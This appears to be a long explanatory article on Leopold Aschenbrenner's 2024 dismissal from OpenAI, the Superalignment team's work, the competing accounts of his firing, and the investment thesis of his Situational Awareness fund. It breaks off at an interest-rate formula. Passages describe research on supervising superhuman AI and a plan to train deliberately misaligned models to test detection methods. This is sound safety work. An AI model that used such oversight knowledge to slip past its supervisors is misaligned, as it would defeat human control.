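# The founding of Situational Awareness LP after Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

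## Aschenbrenner, the Superalignment team and OpenAI before April 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German AI researcher and investor. In April 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed him from its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page series of essays on the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The same day, Dwarkesh Patel released a four-and-a-half-hour podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, in which he introduced him as the founder of an investment firm that already had its first backers. The firm became Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund. Hedge funds are private funds that invest money for wealthy and institutional clients, and they may borrow money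 and bet on prices falling as well as rising.

OpenAI told staff that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, and pointed to a brainstorming document on preparedness for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers. He ties the dismissal to a memo he had written about the company's poor security. He launched the fund about two months after the dismissal. Some former colleagues suspected that he had begun preparing it while OpenAI still employed him, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, which reports this as speculation. If they were right, the launch would look less like a response to losing his job.

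### Economics, Oxford and the FTX Future Fund

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated in 2021 as valedictorian, with majors in mathematics, statistics and economics. At 17 he won a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme of the economist Tyler Cowen, who admired a long theoretical paper Aschenbrenner had written as an undergraduate. *Existential Risk and Growth* examined whether faster economic growth makes human extinction more likely. It concluded that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, so even a short stagnation could be harmful. But it allowed that catastrophe may be unavoidable on any growth path if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research yields diminishing returns.

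An early version of the paper thanks Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for its support and the economist Philip Trammell for his mentorship. Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner also interned at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and wrote a paper with Trammell. He did not pursue a doctorate, partly because Cowen advised against it. In the interview with Patel, he said he was in some sense still doing economics, because he spent his time extending straight lines on logarithmic plots and thinking about feedback loops, as he does in the essays.

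Two of the fund's later backers knew Aschenbrenner well before April 2024. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021. The technology investor Nat Friedman reportedly connected with him in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts. These contacts do not show that he was planning a fund with them, but they help explain the quick launch, because he did not have to find backers among strangers in the eight weeks after his dismissal.

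At Columbia he had co-founded a chapter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Through that network he joined the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its launch post, the fund listed Aschenbrenner as one of four team members and planned to give away at least $100 million that year and in principle up to $1 billion. It wanted projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects, in fields such as AI safety, biological risk and economic growth. The first open round drew about 1,700 applications. The *Future Fund* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, puts the fund's total grants at around $100 million.

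Aschenbrenner's time at the FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. FTX collapsed in November 2022 as a fraud by Bankman-Fried was exposed, and the fund's team resigned on Thursday, 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). In their resignation statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues questioned the integrity of the business that had paid for their work and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its promised grants. Much of the fund's money had in effect come from FTX customers' accounts. Goldman found no evidence that anyone at the Future Fund knew this.

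Aschenbrenner later told Patel that he had seen Bankman-Fried as an extreme risk-taker who tolerated disagreement badly, and that they had fallen out over biosecurity grants he considered poor value. He concluded that people should look hard at the character of successful chief executives. He said this eighteen months after the collapse and weeks after leaving a second employer on bad terms, so hindsight may have affected his memory.

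Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, though the month is uncertain. He has said that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, just before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest. If the company used the customary one-year cliff, he started in the spring of 2023, a little before it announced the Superalignment team.

### What the Superalignment team was for

The team's problem arises from how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, no rater can say with confidence whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, so the ratings no longer provide the information that training needs.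 Raters would face this difficulty constantly with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI wrote that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that it had no solution for steering such a system. It therefore set up a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), to solve the core technical problems in four years. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor.

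The plan relied on AI to do much of the work. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to have it align more capable systems. Before anyone could trust that researcher, the team needed a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge, which it hoped to get partly by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests would catch them. Aschenbrenner described the job as finding the successor to RLHF.

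In December 2023 the team published an experiment on this problem, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), with Aschenbrenner as one of twelve authors. The team had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained this "weak supervisor" on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model, the "strong student", on those labels and compared it with a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. They measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and that copy the student recovered, from 0 if it only matched the supervisor to 1 if it matched the copy. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of the far weaker GPT-2, plain training recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and a method that encouraged the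 student to make confident predictions recovered nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to real chatbot training. The paper also cautions that a small model's mistakes may not resemble those of a human supervisor.

Researchers still use the measure. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model worked on the same problem using two small open models. They scored 0.97, where two human researchers had scored 0.23 in a week. This was a narrow version of the automated researcher OpenAI had planned for in 2023. The best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

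Aschenbrenner also worked to draw outsiders into the field. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in grants to academics, nonprofits and students. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists Aschenbrenner first among its contributors. On his own site, Aschenbrenner (2023) wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that he was excited to have made the programme happen.

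The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then also at OpenAI, told Goldman that a proposal for marking AI-generated text had been languishing until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it. A current OpenAI researcher recalled that he antagonised his superiors in meetings to an alarming degree. One former staff member remembered him giving a talk to the whole company that previewed themes of his later essays. The talk bears on the disputed order of events because it suggests that he had the ideas before his dismissal, but it is not evidence that he was already planning a fund.

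### The promise of 20% of compute

When OpenAI created the team, it publicly pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the team's work over four years. AI research needs compute, and teams inside a laboratory compete for it, so the pledge was a promise that long-term safety work would not lose out each time a product needed the chips. Aschenbrenner says that many people joined because of the pledge.

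*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never received that share, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got an ordinary quarterly allocation far below 20%, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to questions. However, Leike wrote under his own name that his team had at times been "struggling for compute", and Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company had decided not to keep the commitment.

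The wording of OpenAI's promise was open to interpretation. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team was arguably never entitled to all of it. On the most lenient reading, ten months of meagre allocations did not yet break the promise. That reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's refusal of the team's smaller requests and its decision to close the team with more than three of the four years left.

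### The nonprofit board and the crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still governed the company that built and sold its models. The directors had to put the mission of making AGI benefit humanity ahead of any duty to investors. In November 2023, shortly before Thanksgiving, they used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal and gave Altman the news himself.

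Employees circulated a letter against the board, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever and several of the other directors who had voted against Altman left the board. Aschenbrenner did not sign the letter, though he says he was pressured to. He thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them.

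This history put employees who dealt with the board in an awkward position. The directors existed to guard OpenAI's mission, so a researcher who thought the company was neglecting it had every reason to tell them. But they had just tried and failed to remove the man who ran the company, and a manager could easily take a complaint to them as an attack on the leadership, or at least as a way around the chain of command. Aschenbrenner had sent board members his 2023 security memo, in which he wrote that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft by foreign actors. He says that when a company lawyer questioned him in the spring of 2024, the questions covered his loyalty and what he had been doing during the board crisis. The account is his alone, but one would expect such questions from a leadership that had survived such a fight.

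The crisis also deprived the Superalignment team of Sutskever's protection. He never came back to work after Altman's return, and Kahn's sources say he had no part in directing the team from then on. They considered him the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the compute shortage grew worse after November, while another insisted it had been there from the start, and both accounts may be right.

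### The end of the team

Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024, about a month after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. Leike resigned within days and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kahn counted at least six more safety researchers, from various teams, who had left in recent months.

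Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike but favored a different approach to safety, with rigorous testing of the models the company was building and less weight on theoretical methods for controlling far more capable ones. That approach is defensible as a research strategy, and Aschenbrenner allowed that reasonable people could disagree about how much compute the team should have had. But he objected that OpenAI had made a public commitment, used it to recruit people, and dropped it in under a year.

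### Timeline, 2023 to 2024

- Spring 2023 (probable): Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI.
- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and the 20% pledge.
- About September 2023: Aschenbrenner writes the brainstorming document.
- During 2023 (month uncertain): He sends the security memo to members of the board.
- November 2023: The board removes Altman, who returns within days.
- December 2023: The team publishes its weak-to-strong paper, and OpenAI opens the grants programme.
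- April 2024: OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner.
- Mid-May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI disbands the team.
- 4 June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes the essays and announces the investment firm.
- November 2024: The fund makes a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

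## Why OpenAI dismissed him: the two accounts

### OpenAI's account

In April 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, citing a person with knowledge of the matter. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The reporters could not establish what either man had leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever.

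OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois responded to Aschenbrenner's account in a July 2024 statement to the New York Times. She said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation" (*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024). She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, including his description of its security.

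OpenAI has not argued its case at length, but a defender could make a reasonable one, largely from Aschenbrenner's own admissions. He agrees that he sent the brainstorming document to three people outside the company. He decided himself what was sensitive in it, and does not claim that anyone else cleared the external version. The internal version mentioned a future computing cluster, so it drew on company plans as well as his own ideas. A company that leaves such decisions to each employee has no working rule on confidentiality, and Aschenbrenner himself had been telling OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely. The dismissal of Izmailov, who had no known part in the security memo, also fits an inquiry into leaks better than a plan to get rid of one critic.

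In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote an open letter asking for protection if they disclosed information about risks. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam replied, in a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*, that the laboratories had always let their staff voice fears about AGI in public, with one red line: "Don't share confidential info." Achiam was not discussing Aschenbrenner, but under such a rule OpenAI could tolerate a researcher's opinions and still dismiss him over a document.

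### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his version to Patel within two months of losing his job, in an interview that also publicised his new fund. His account begins in 2023 with the security memo, in which he wrote that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. He gave the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and says most of them called it helpful.

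A few weeks later, he says, a major security incident prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had pressed managers about security. Human resources (HR) gave him an official warning. By his account, an HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he could have been more diplomatic.

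OpenAI promoted him a few months before it dismissed him, and he recalls Sutskever writing in support that the company was lucky to have him. His dates suggest, but do not establish, that the promotion came after the warning. If it did, whoever approved it did not think the memo disqualified him.

In the spring of 2024 a company lawyer called Aschenbrenner in for a talk that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about his loyalty and his conduct during the board crisis. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. It had gone through all his digital files from his time at the company, which he says is how it found the alleged leak.

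Aschenbrenner does not make clear whether OpenAI searched his files before or after his meeting with the lawyer. If OpenAI asked about his opinions first and searched his files afterwards, it was probably looking for grounds to dismiss him. Mowshowitz reads the story that way, and so does Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, published the same week as the interview. But Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the brainstorming document. Someone must have asked him about the document during the investigation, and OpenAI may have known of it from the start. Neither side has said publicly what prompted the inquiry.

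He responds to the charge of being unforthcoming by saying that the document was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write. He had shared it as a Google Doc from his work account, which people trying to hide a leak usually wouldn't do. OpenAI also disliked how he engaged on policy. It cited his conversations with outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. It also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier.

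OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first shares vested. It still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused because he wanted to be free to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, another employee, who resigned the same month, said his exit papers barred him from criticising the company and he would lose equity that had already vested if he didn't sign. Aschenbrenner's shares had not vested, so OpenAI was offering him something he would otherwise have lost. He told Patel that attaching such a condition to a severance agreement might be different.

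Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI timed the dismissal to gain this leverage. That is possible, but any company that has decided to dismiss someone saves money by doing it before the shares vest. The refusal shows that Aschenbrenner gave up a large sum to be able to tell his story. It is weaker evidence that the story is accurate, since he also had essays to publish and a fund to promote, and an agreement might have restricted what he could say while doing either.

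### Whether the brainstorming document was confidential

The document set out Aschenbrenner's ideas on the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and he says he wanted feedback on them. He removed the reference to the future cluster before sharing it. A link to some internal slides remained, but the outside readers could not open it. He says that when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

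Aschenbrenner replies that the date was no secret. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year deadline, ending in mid-2027, and he says Altman mentioned such timelines in public all the time. Transformer also makes this point in his defence. The argument is partly persuasive, but a public deadline for a research problem is not quite the same as a company's internal expectation of when AGI will arrive.

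It also leaves out the second half of the line. An outsider who read that OpenAI was planning for AGI within about four years, and had set no timelines for getting ready, would learn something unflattering that the July announcement did not contain. The company had a better case than Aschenbrenner's retelling suggests if the line described OpenAI's actual planning, but if it only gave his opinion of what OpenAI ought to do, the charge was as weak as Patel thought it sounded.

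Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI researchers shared safety ideas with outsiders for feedback all the time, which is plausible for a team that published its research and ran a grants programme for academics. But a company may tolerate a practice that its written rules forbid, and enforce those rules only when it looks more closely at someone. His former colleagues' reactions do not settle whether the practice was permitted. He says that he spoke to a few dozen of them and that all thought the dismissal "insane". Mowshowitz takes this as confirmation that Aschenbrenner's conversations with outsiders were within OpenAI's norms. However, Aschenbrenner reported only his colleagues' astonishment, and people who stay in touch with a dismissed colleague are likely to be on his side.

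One could settle most of the question with the internal and external versions of the document, the record of who opened it, and OpenAI's confidentiality policy from autumn 2023. To judge whether the company singled him out, one would also need to know how it treated other employees who shared similar drafts.

### Whether the security memo caused the dismissal

Calling the memo a cause of the dismissal could mean that OpenAI wanted Aschenbrenner out because of the memo and used the document as an excuse. It could also mean that OpenAI acted on both the memo and the document, and would have kept him if he had never sent the memo to the board. Or it could mean only that the memo counted against him, and that OpenAI would have dismissed him over the document anyway.

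Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the memo was a major reason, and that his earlier warning was why this was "a firing and not a warning". By this account, the memo was a necessary cause but not the only one, since the document alone would have led to a warning and his record made it a dismissal. Others go further. Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner called the memo the real reason for his dismissal, and Mowshowitz suggests describing him as "fired for whistleblowing under false pretenses", which would make the memo the sole cause.

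| Role of the memo | Does Aschenbrenner claim it? | Does OpenAI's denial exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | No, he says OpenAI also acted on the document and lesser charges | Yes |
| Necessary cause | Yes, he says OpenAI told him so | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Aggravating factor | He claims more than this | No |

Read in the ordinary way, the two accounts contradict each other, because if OpenAI would have kept Aschenbrenner but for the memo, then the memo helped lead to his separation. On a narrower reading, they could both be true. Bourgeois was speaking of the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, and OpenAI may have seen the warning as a penalty for how he raised them, bypassing his managers and showing little tact. The company could then honestly say that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, even if the warning had. Goldman's paraphrase leaves less room for this reading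 because it extends the denial to concerns he took to the board, but the sentence the Times quoted does not mention the board. In the statement the Times printed, Bourgeois also did not deny that OpenAI had given Aschenbrenner a warning.

Employers commonly punish a second offence more heavily than a first, whatever the first one was. This makes the remark Aschenbrenner reports easier to believe, and also less sinister than it sounds. The fairness of his dismissal then depends largely on whether he deserved the warning. Patel told him that a defender of OpenAI would object to his going outside the chain of command. But Patel also thought it odd for HR to treat the board as an adversary, given the directors' duty to the mission. If the warning was improper, a dismissal that depended on it was unfair, even if he had broken a rule by sharing the document.

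The timing is evidence against the memo being the only cause of his dismissal. OpenAI could have dismissed him when he sent it, but instead warned him and kept him on for months. The board crisis, however, may have hardened the leadership's attitude in the meantime. The written warning, the termination letter and any notes of the dismissal meeting would show whether OpenAI gave him the explanation he reports. A recommendation from the investigators would be even better evidence if it stated what penalty they thought the document alone deserved.

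### Which security incident he meant

The Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, according to two people familiar with the incident. They did not make the breach public or tell the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

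The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a recent podcast. Bourgeois objected to his characterisation of the incident, which she said OpenAI had addressed and shared with its board before he joined the company. Another reprint, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, omits her objection.

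The order of events Aschenbrenner describes does not fit the 2023 breach, which OpenAI dealt with before he joined. He says he wrote an internal memo, the incident occurred a few weeks later, and he then went to the board. He must therefore have been working at OpenAI before the incident. If both sides have their dates right, they are talking about different incidents, and Bourgeois's correction is accurate about the breach the Times reported but does not address what Aschenbrenner told Patel.

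Alternatively, Aschenbrenner may have learned of the early breach only after writing his memo and later remembered it as a new event, or he may have put the memo too early in his story. The Times may also have had unpublished reasons for believing that he meant the 2023 breach. Its statement that he sent the memo "after the breach" would be true even if months had passed between the two.

According to a footnote in the interview transcript on Patel's site, an item previously linked from the words about a major security incident was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify the item. The transcript first appeared a month before the Times story, so the item could be that story only if someone added the link later. An archived copy of the page might show what it was. Identifying the incident itself would require OpenAI's security log for 2023, the dated memo, the message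 that accompanied it to the board and Aschenbrenner's start date.

A mistake about the incident would weaken his explanation of why he went to the board, but HR could have warned him whether or not he was mistaken. The breach supports his general complaint, since an outsider did steal technical information from OpenAI. In the executives' assessment, though, the thief was not a foreign agent and did not get the model weights.

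### How strong the evidence is

Nearly everything known about what happened inside OpenAI during the dispute comes from Aschenbrenner. Articles that retell his interview, including Transformer's and Mowshowitz's, add commentary but no second witness, and Mowshowitz warns that readers have only one side. OpenAI's statement confirms that he raised security concerns, and the Times reported that a memo went to the board. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the HR employee's remark, the lawyer's questions and the explanation he says OpenAI gave for firing him. He spoke on the record and admitted things that did not help him, which makes him more credible than an anonymous source. But he was talking about an employer he had reason to resent, to an interviewer who introduced him as a friend.

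OpenAI's account is less detailed than Aschenbrenner's. It reached the public through an unnamed source, a short statement and what Aschenbrenner says the company told him. The company did not respond to Transformer's questions in June 2024, but employers often avoid discussing dismissals publicly, so its silence is weak evidence that his account was true.

Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied through spokespeople that the exchange took place, and Goldman writes that the allegation had nothing to do with the dismissal.

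OpenAI made a similar case in October 2026 when it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns were the reason. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator he was responsible for dealing with. These firings involved other people and came more than two years later, so they don't prove anything about Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.

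Two members of OpenAI's 2023 board testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified about his "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Their testimony makes it easier to believe that the leadership resented an employee who went to the directors. But both witnesses had tried to remove Altman, and they were testifying about his conduct, not Aschenbrenner's dismissal. The Decoder's 2026 article on the fund still described the leak as alleged and reported Aschenbrenner's denial. The people best placed to add to this are the lawyer who questioned Aschenbrenner, the HR employee who warned him and the board members who received his memo.

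## The June 2024 launch and the case for the fund

Aschenbrenner told his side of the dismissal on 4 June 2024, when he put the essays online and Patel released the interview. In the interview's opening minute, Patel announced that Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm with "anchor investments" from Nat Friedman, Friedman's investing partner Daniel Gross, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, co-founders of Stripe. An anchor investor is an early backer whose commitment lets a fund start and helps attract others.

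Two remarks suggest that Aschenbrenner and Patel recorded the interview in late May 2024. Aschenbrenner says that the chipmaker Nvidia had its first blockbuster earnings call "exactly a year ago today", though he may have been using "exactly" loosely. That call took place on 24 May 2023. Patel describes the departures of Sutskever and Leike, who left in mid-May, as the news of "last week". If the late May date is right, the four backers had committed within about six weeks of the dismissal. Patel also says that Aschenbrenner is releasing the essays "today", so the two men must have planned to release the interview and the essays on the same day.

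The interview publicised both the essays and the firm, though it covers the firm for only about eleven minutes near the end. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), published on 23 June, drew ten takeaways from the essays and introduced their author as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI.

### The investment thesis in the essays

Much of the series deals with security, alignment and rivalry with China. The part that matters to an investor starts with the computing power used to train the largest AI systems, which had grown roughly threefold a year for almost a decade. Algorithms were improving at a similar pace. In the introduction to *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" if these trends continued. Each step toward it would need a much larger cluster of chips working together to train a model, and somebody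 would have to supply the chips, the buildings and the electricity.

He put numbers on this in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the essay closest to an investment case. It projects the size of the largest single training cluster, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Year | Size in H100 chips | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 megawatts |
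| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions of dollars | about 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 gigawatts |

The costs are for building a cluster, which is why his figure for GPT-4 is five times the $100 million often quoted for renting the chips during training. The 2030 cluster would use more than 20% of US electricity production. His case for AGI did not depend on anyone building the 2030 cluster, because he thought one costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough.

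Early cluster growth roughly matched his projections. By 2024 the largest clusters had about 100,000 H100s and drew around 150 megawatts. Plans for the largest 2026 sites called for about 400,000 newer chips, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, and about 900 megawatts. Total spending has exceeded his forecast. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year by mid-2026.

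The later steps look harder. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected the largest clusters of 2030 to need around five gigawatts, a twentieth of Aschenbrenner's figure. It based this on American companies' plans at a time when the largest clusters under construction had 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that the head of the utility NextEra said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five, let alone ten, would "take some work". The paper proposes linking smaller sites in different places so that they train one model together. This would let training grow without a single ten-gigawatt site, a possibility Aschenbrenner had noted himself.

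He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and argued that American natural gas could supply the power. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 blog post that checks his predictions, credits him with seeing the power shortage before it became the industry consensus. But it reports that waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years, whereas he had written that companies could build efficient gas plants in about two. That error would matter less to an investor than to a builder, since a long shortage raises the value of existing power plants and equipment.

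### Whether AI could earn enough

Companies would keep spending on this scale only if AI brought in enough money. Aschenbrenner's test was whether one large technology company could earn $100 billion a year from it. In the interview he took Microsoft Office, with about 300 million subscribers, and supposed that a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on. That makes 100 million × $100 × 12, or $120 billion a year, which he rounded to $100 billion. (The essay uses 350 million subscribers, which would give $140 billion.)

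Patel objected that $100 a month was a lot for a third of Office users to pay. Aschenbrenner replied that it would pay for itself if it saved the average office worker a few hours a month. This shows that the price could be worth paying, but not that 100 million people would pay it or that Microsoft could charge it despite competition. Elsewhere in the interview, he admitted that he might be overrating revenue because he assumed everyone would adopt the technology.

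The cluster essay also extrapolates from OpenAI's revenue, which had reportedly doubled in six months, from an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner supposed that a large company would reach $10 billion by early 2025 and keep doubling every six months, and concluded that it would pass $100 billion in mid-2026. His assumptions imply a slightly later date, since a tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, or twenty months. He called the extrapolation very naive. The forecast mattered to the fund because he expected the share prices of the largest technology companies to jump once AI became their main source of growth.

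### Why he wanted a fund

When Patel asked why anyone who expected AGI within a few years would start an investment firm, Aschenbrenner first said that capital would still matter afterwards. He expected the decade after AGI to bring explosive growth and political upheaval, in which people with money would have influence. He also thought investors could earn a great deal before then. If market prices came to reflect AGI tomorrow, he said, an investor could "maybe make 100x", and more by making the right bets in the right order. He didn't explain how he got the hundredfold figure.

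He also wanted independence. Most of the people who saw AGI coming worked at the laboratories or in other positions where they could not speak freely. He planned the firm as a "brain trust" on AI, whose research would guide its investments and let him speak publicly and advise important people. Patel compared this to an earlier hedge fund run by the investor Peter Thiel, which had been described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said he would try to build such a fund, although both men agreed that Thiel's had done badly. He said "the bear case" was that such a fund could be too theoretical.

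Aschenbrenner also gave a personal reason, in the form of a joke he attributed to a friend. If AGI came this decade, his intelligence would lose its market value, but the firm would already have turned it into capital. If AGI did not come, the firm would do poorly, but he would still be in his twenties and smart. The joke does not mention the firm's investors, who would bear most of the loss if AGI did not come.

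The announcement left some doubt about whether the firm would invest in startups or public markets. In a post on the EA Forum, Caruso quotes a report in The Information that it would back startups. But in the interview, Aschenbrenner talked almost entirely about listed companies and government bonds. Another investor in the fund later recalled asking him why he had not chosen venture capital, the usual way to invest in startups. According to Fortune (2025), he answered that AGI would affect the world economy so much that investors could fully profit only in "the most liquid markets in the world", where they can buy and sell large amounts quickly. The fund did go on to bet on public companies rather than startups, according to Fortune (2026).

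Aschenbrenner wanted to move from one industry to the next as the effects of AI spread, and eventually to profit from falling prices. The bets he described would be hard to make through a venture fund, which buys stakes in private companies and typically holds them for years.

### The planned order of bets

Aschenbrenner looked for companies with what he called "AI beta", meaning a large share of their business already came from AI. If spending on AI doubled three times, to eight times its current level, a company that gets 80% of its revenue from AI would grow to 6.6 times its former size, even if the rest of its business stood still. Under the same conditions, a company that gets 3% of its revenue from AI would grow by only 21%.

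He used this reasoning to explain why Nvidia had been "the only bet" over the previous year. A colleague had preferred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, because it would profit whichever firm designed the best ones. Aschenbrenner thought the colleague was basically right about the risk of relying on Nvidia. But AI was then only a couple of percent of TSMC's business, so even if that part had doubled several times, the company's total revenue would barely have grown.

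By 2024 the opportunities were broadening. TSMC expected AI to provide about 20% of its revenue by 2027, and Aschenbrenner also mentioned companies that make memory, package chips or generate power. According to the cluster essay, these suppliers came next because advanced packaging, which connects chips to their memory, and the memory itself were already limiting the supply of AI chips. He expected power to become the largest constraint. Utilities had raised their forecast for five-year growth in electricity demand from 2.6% to 4.7%, but he considered even that far too low.

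Large technology companies would follow. He did not much care about Google while its AI revenue was in the tens of billions, because that was small beside the rest of its business. He thought its share price would probably explode if that revenue reached $100 billion. He was pessimistic about companies that sell products built on other firms' models, because he expected more capable models to make those products unnecessary.

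He expected the sequence to end with "the big bond short", a bet that government bonds would fall in price. He also said investors would have to judge correctly whether and when governments would nationalise AI. The essays predict some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so by his forecast the state might take control of the most valuable AI businesses just as they began to pay off.

### Interest rates and the bet against bonds

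Aschenbrenner expected AI to drive up real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. Companies would borrow heavily to build clusters and then automated factories. At the same time, people who expected to be much richer in future would see less reason to save, so lenders would have less money to offer. Economists summarise the saving side of this argument in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

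r = ρ + θg

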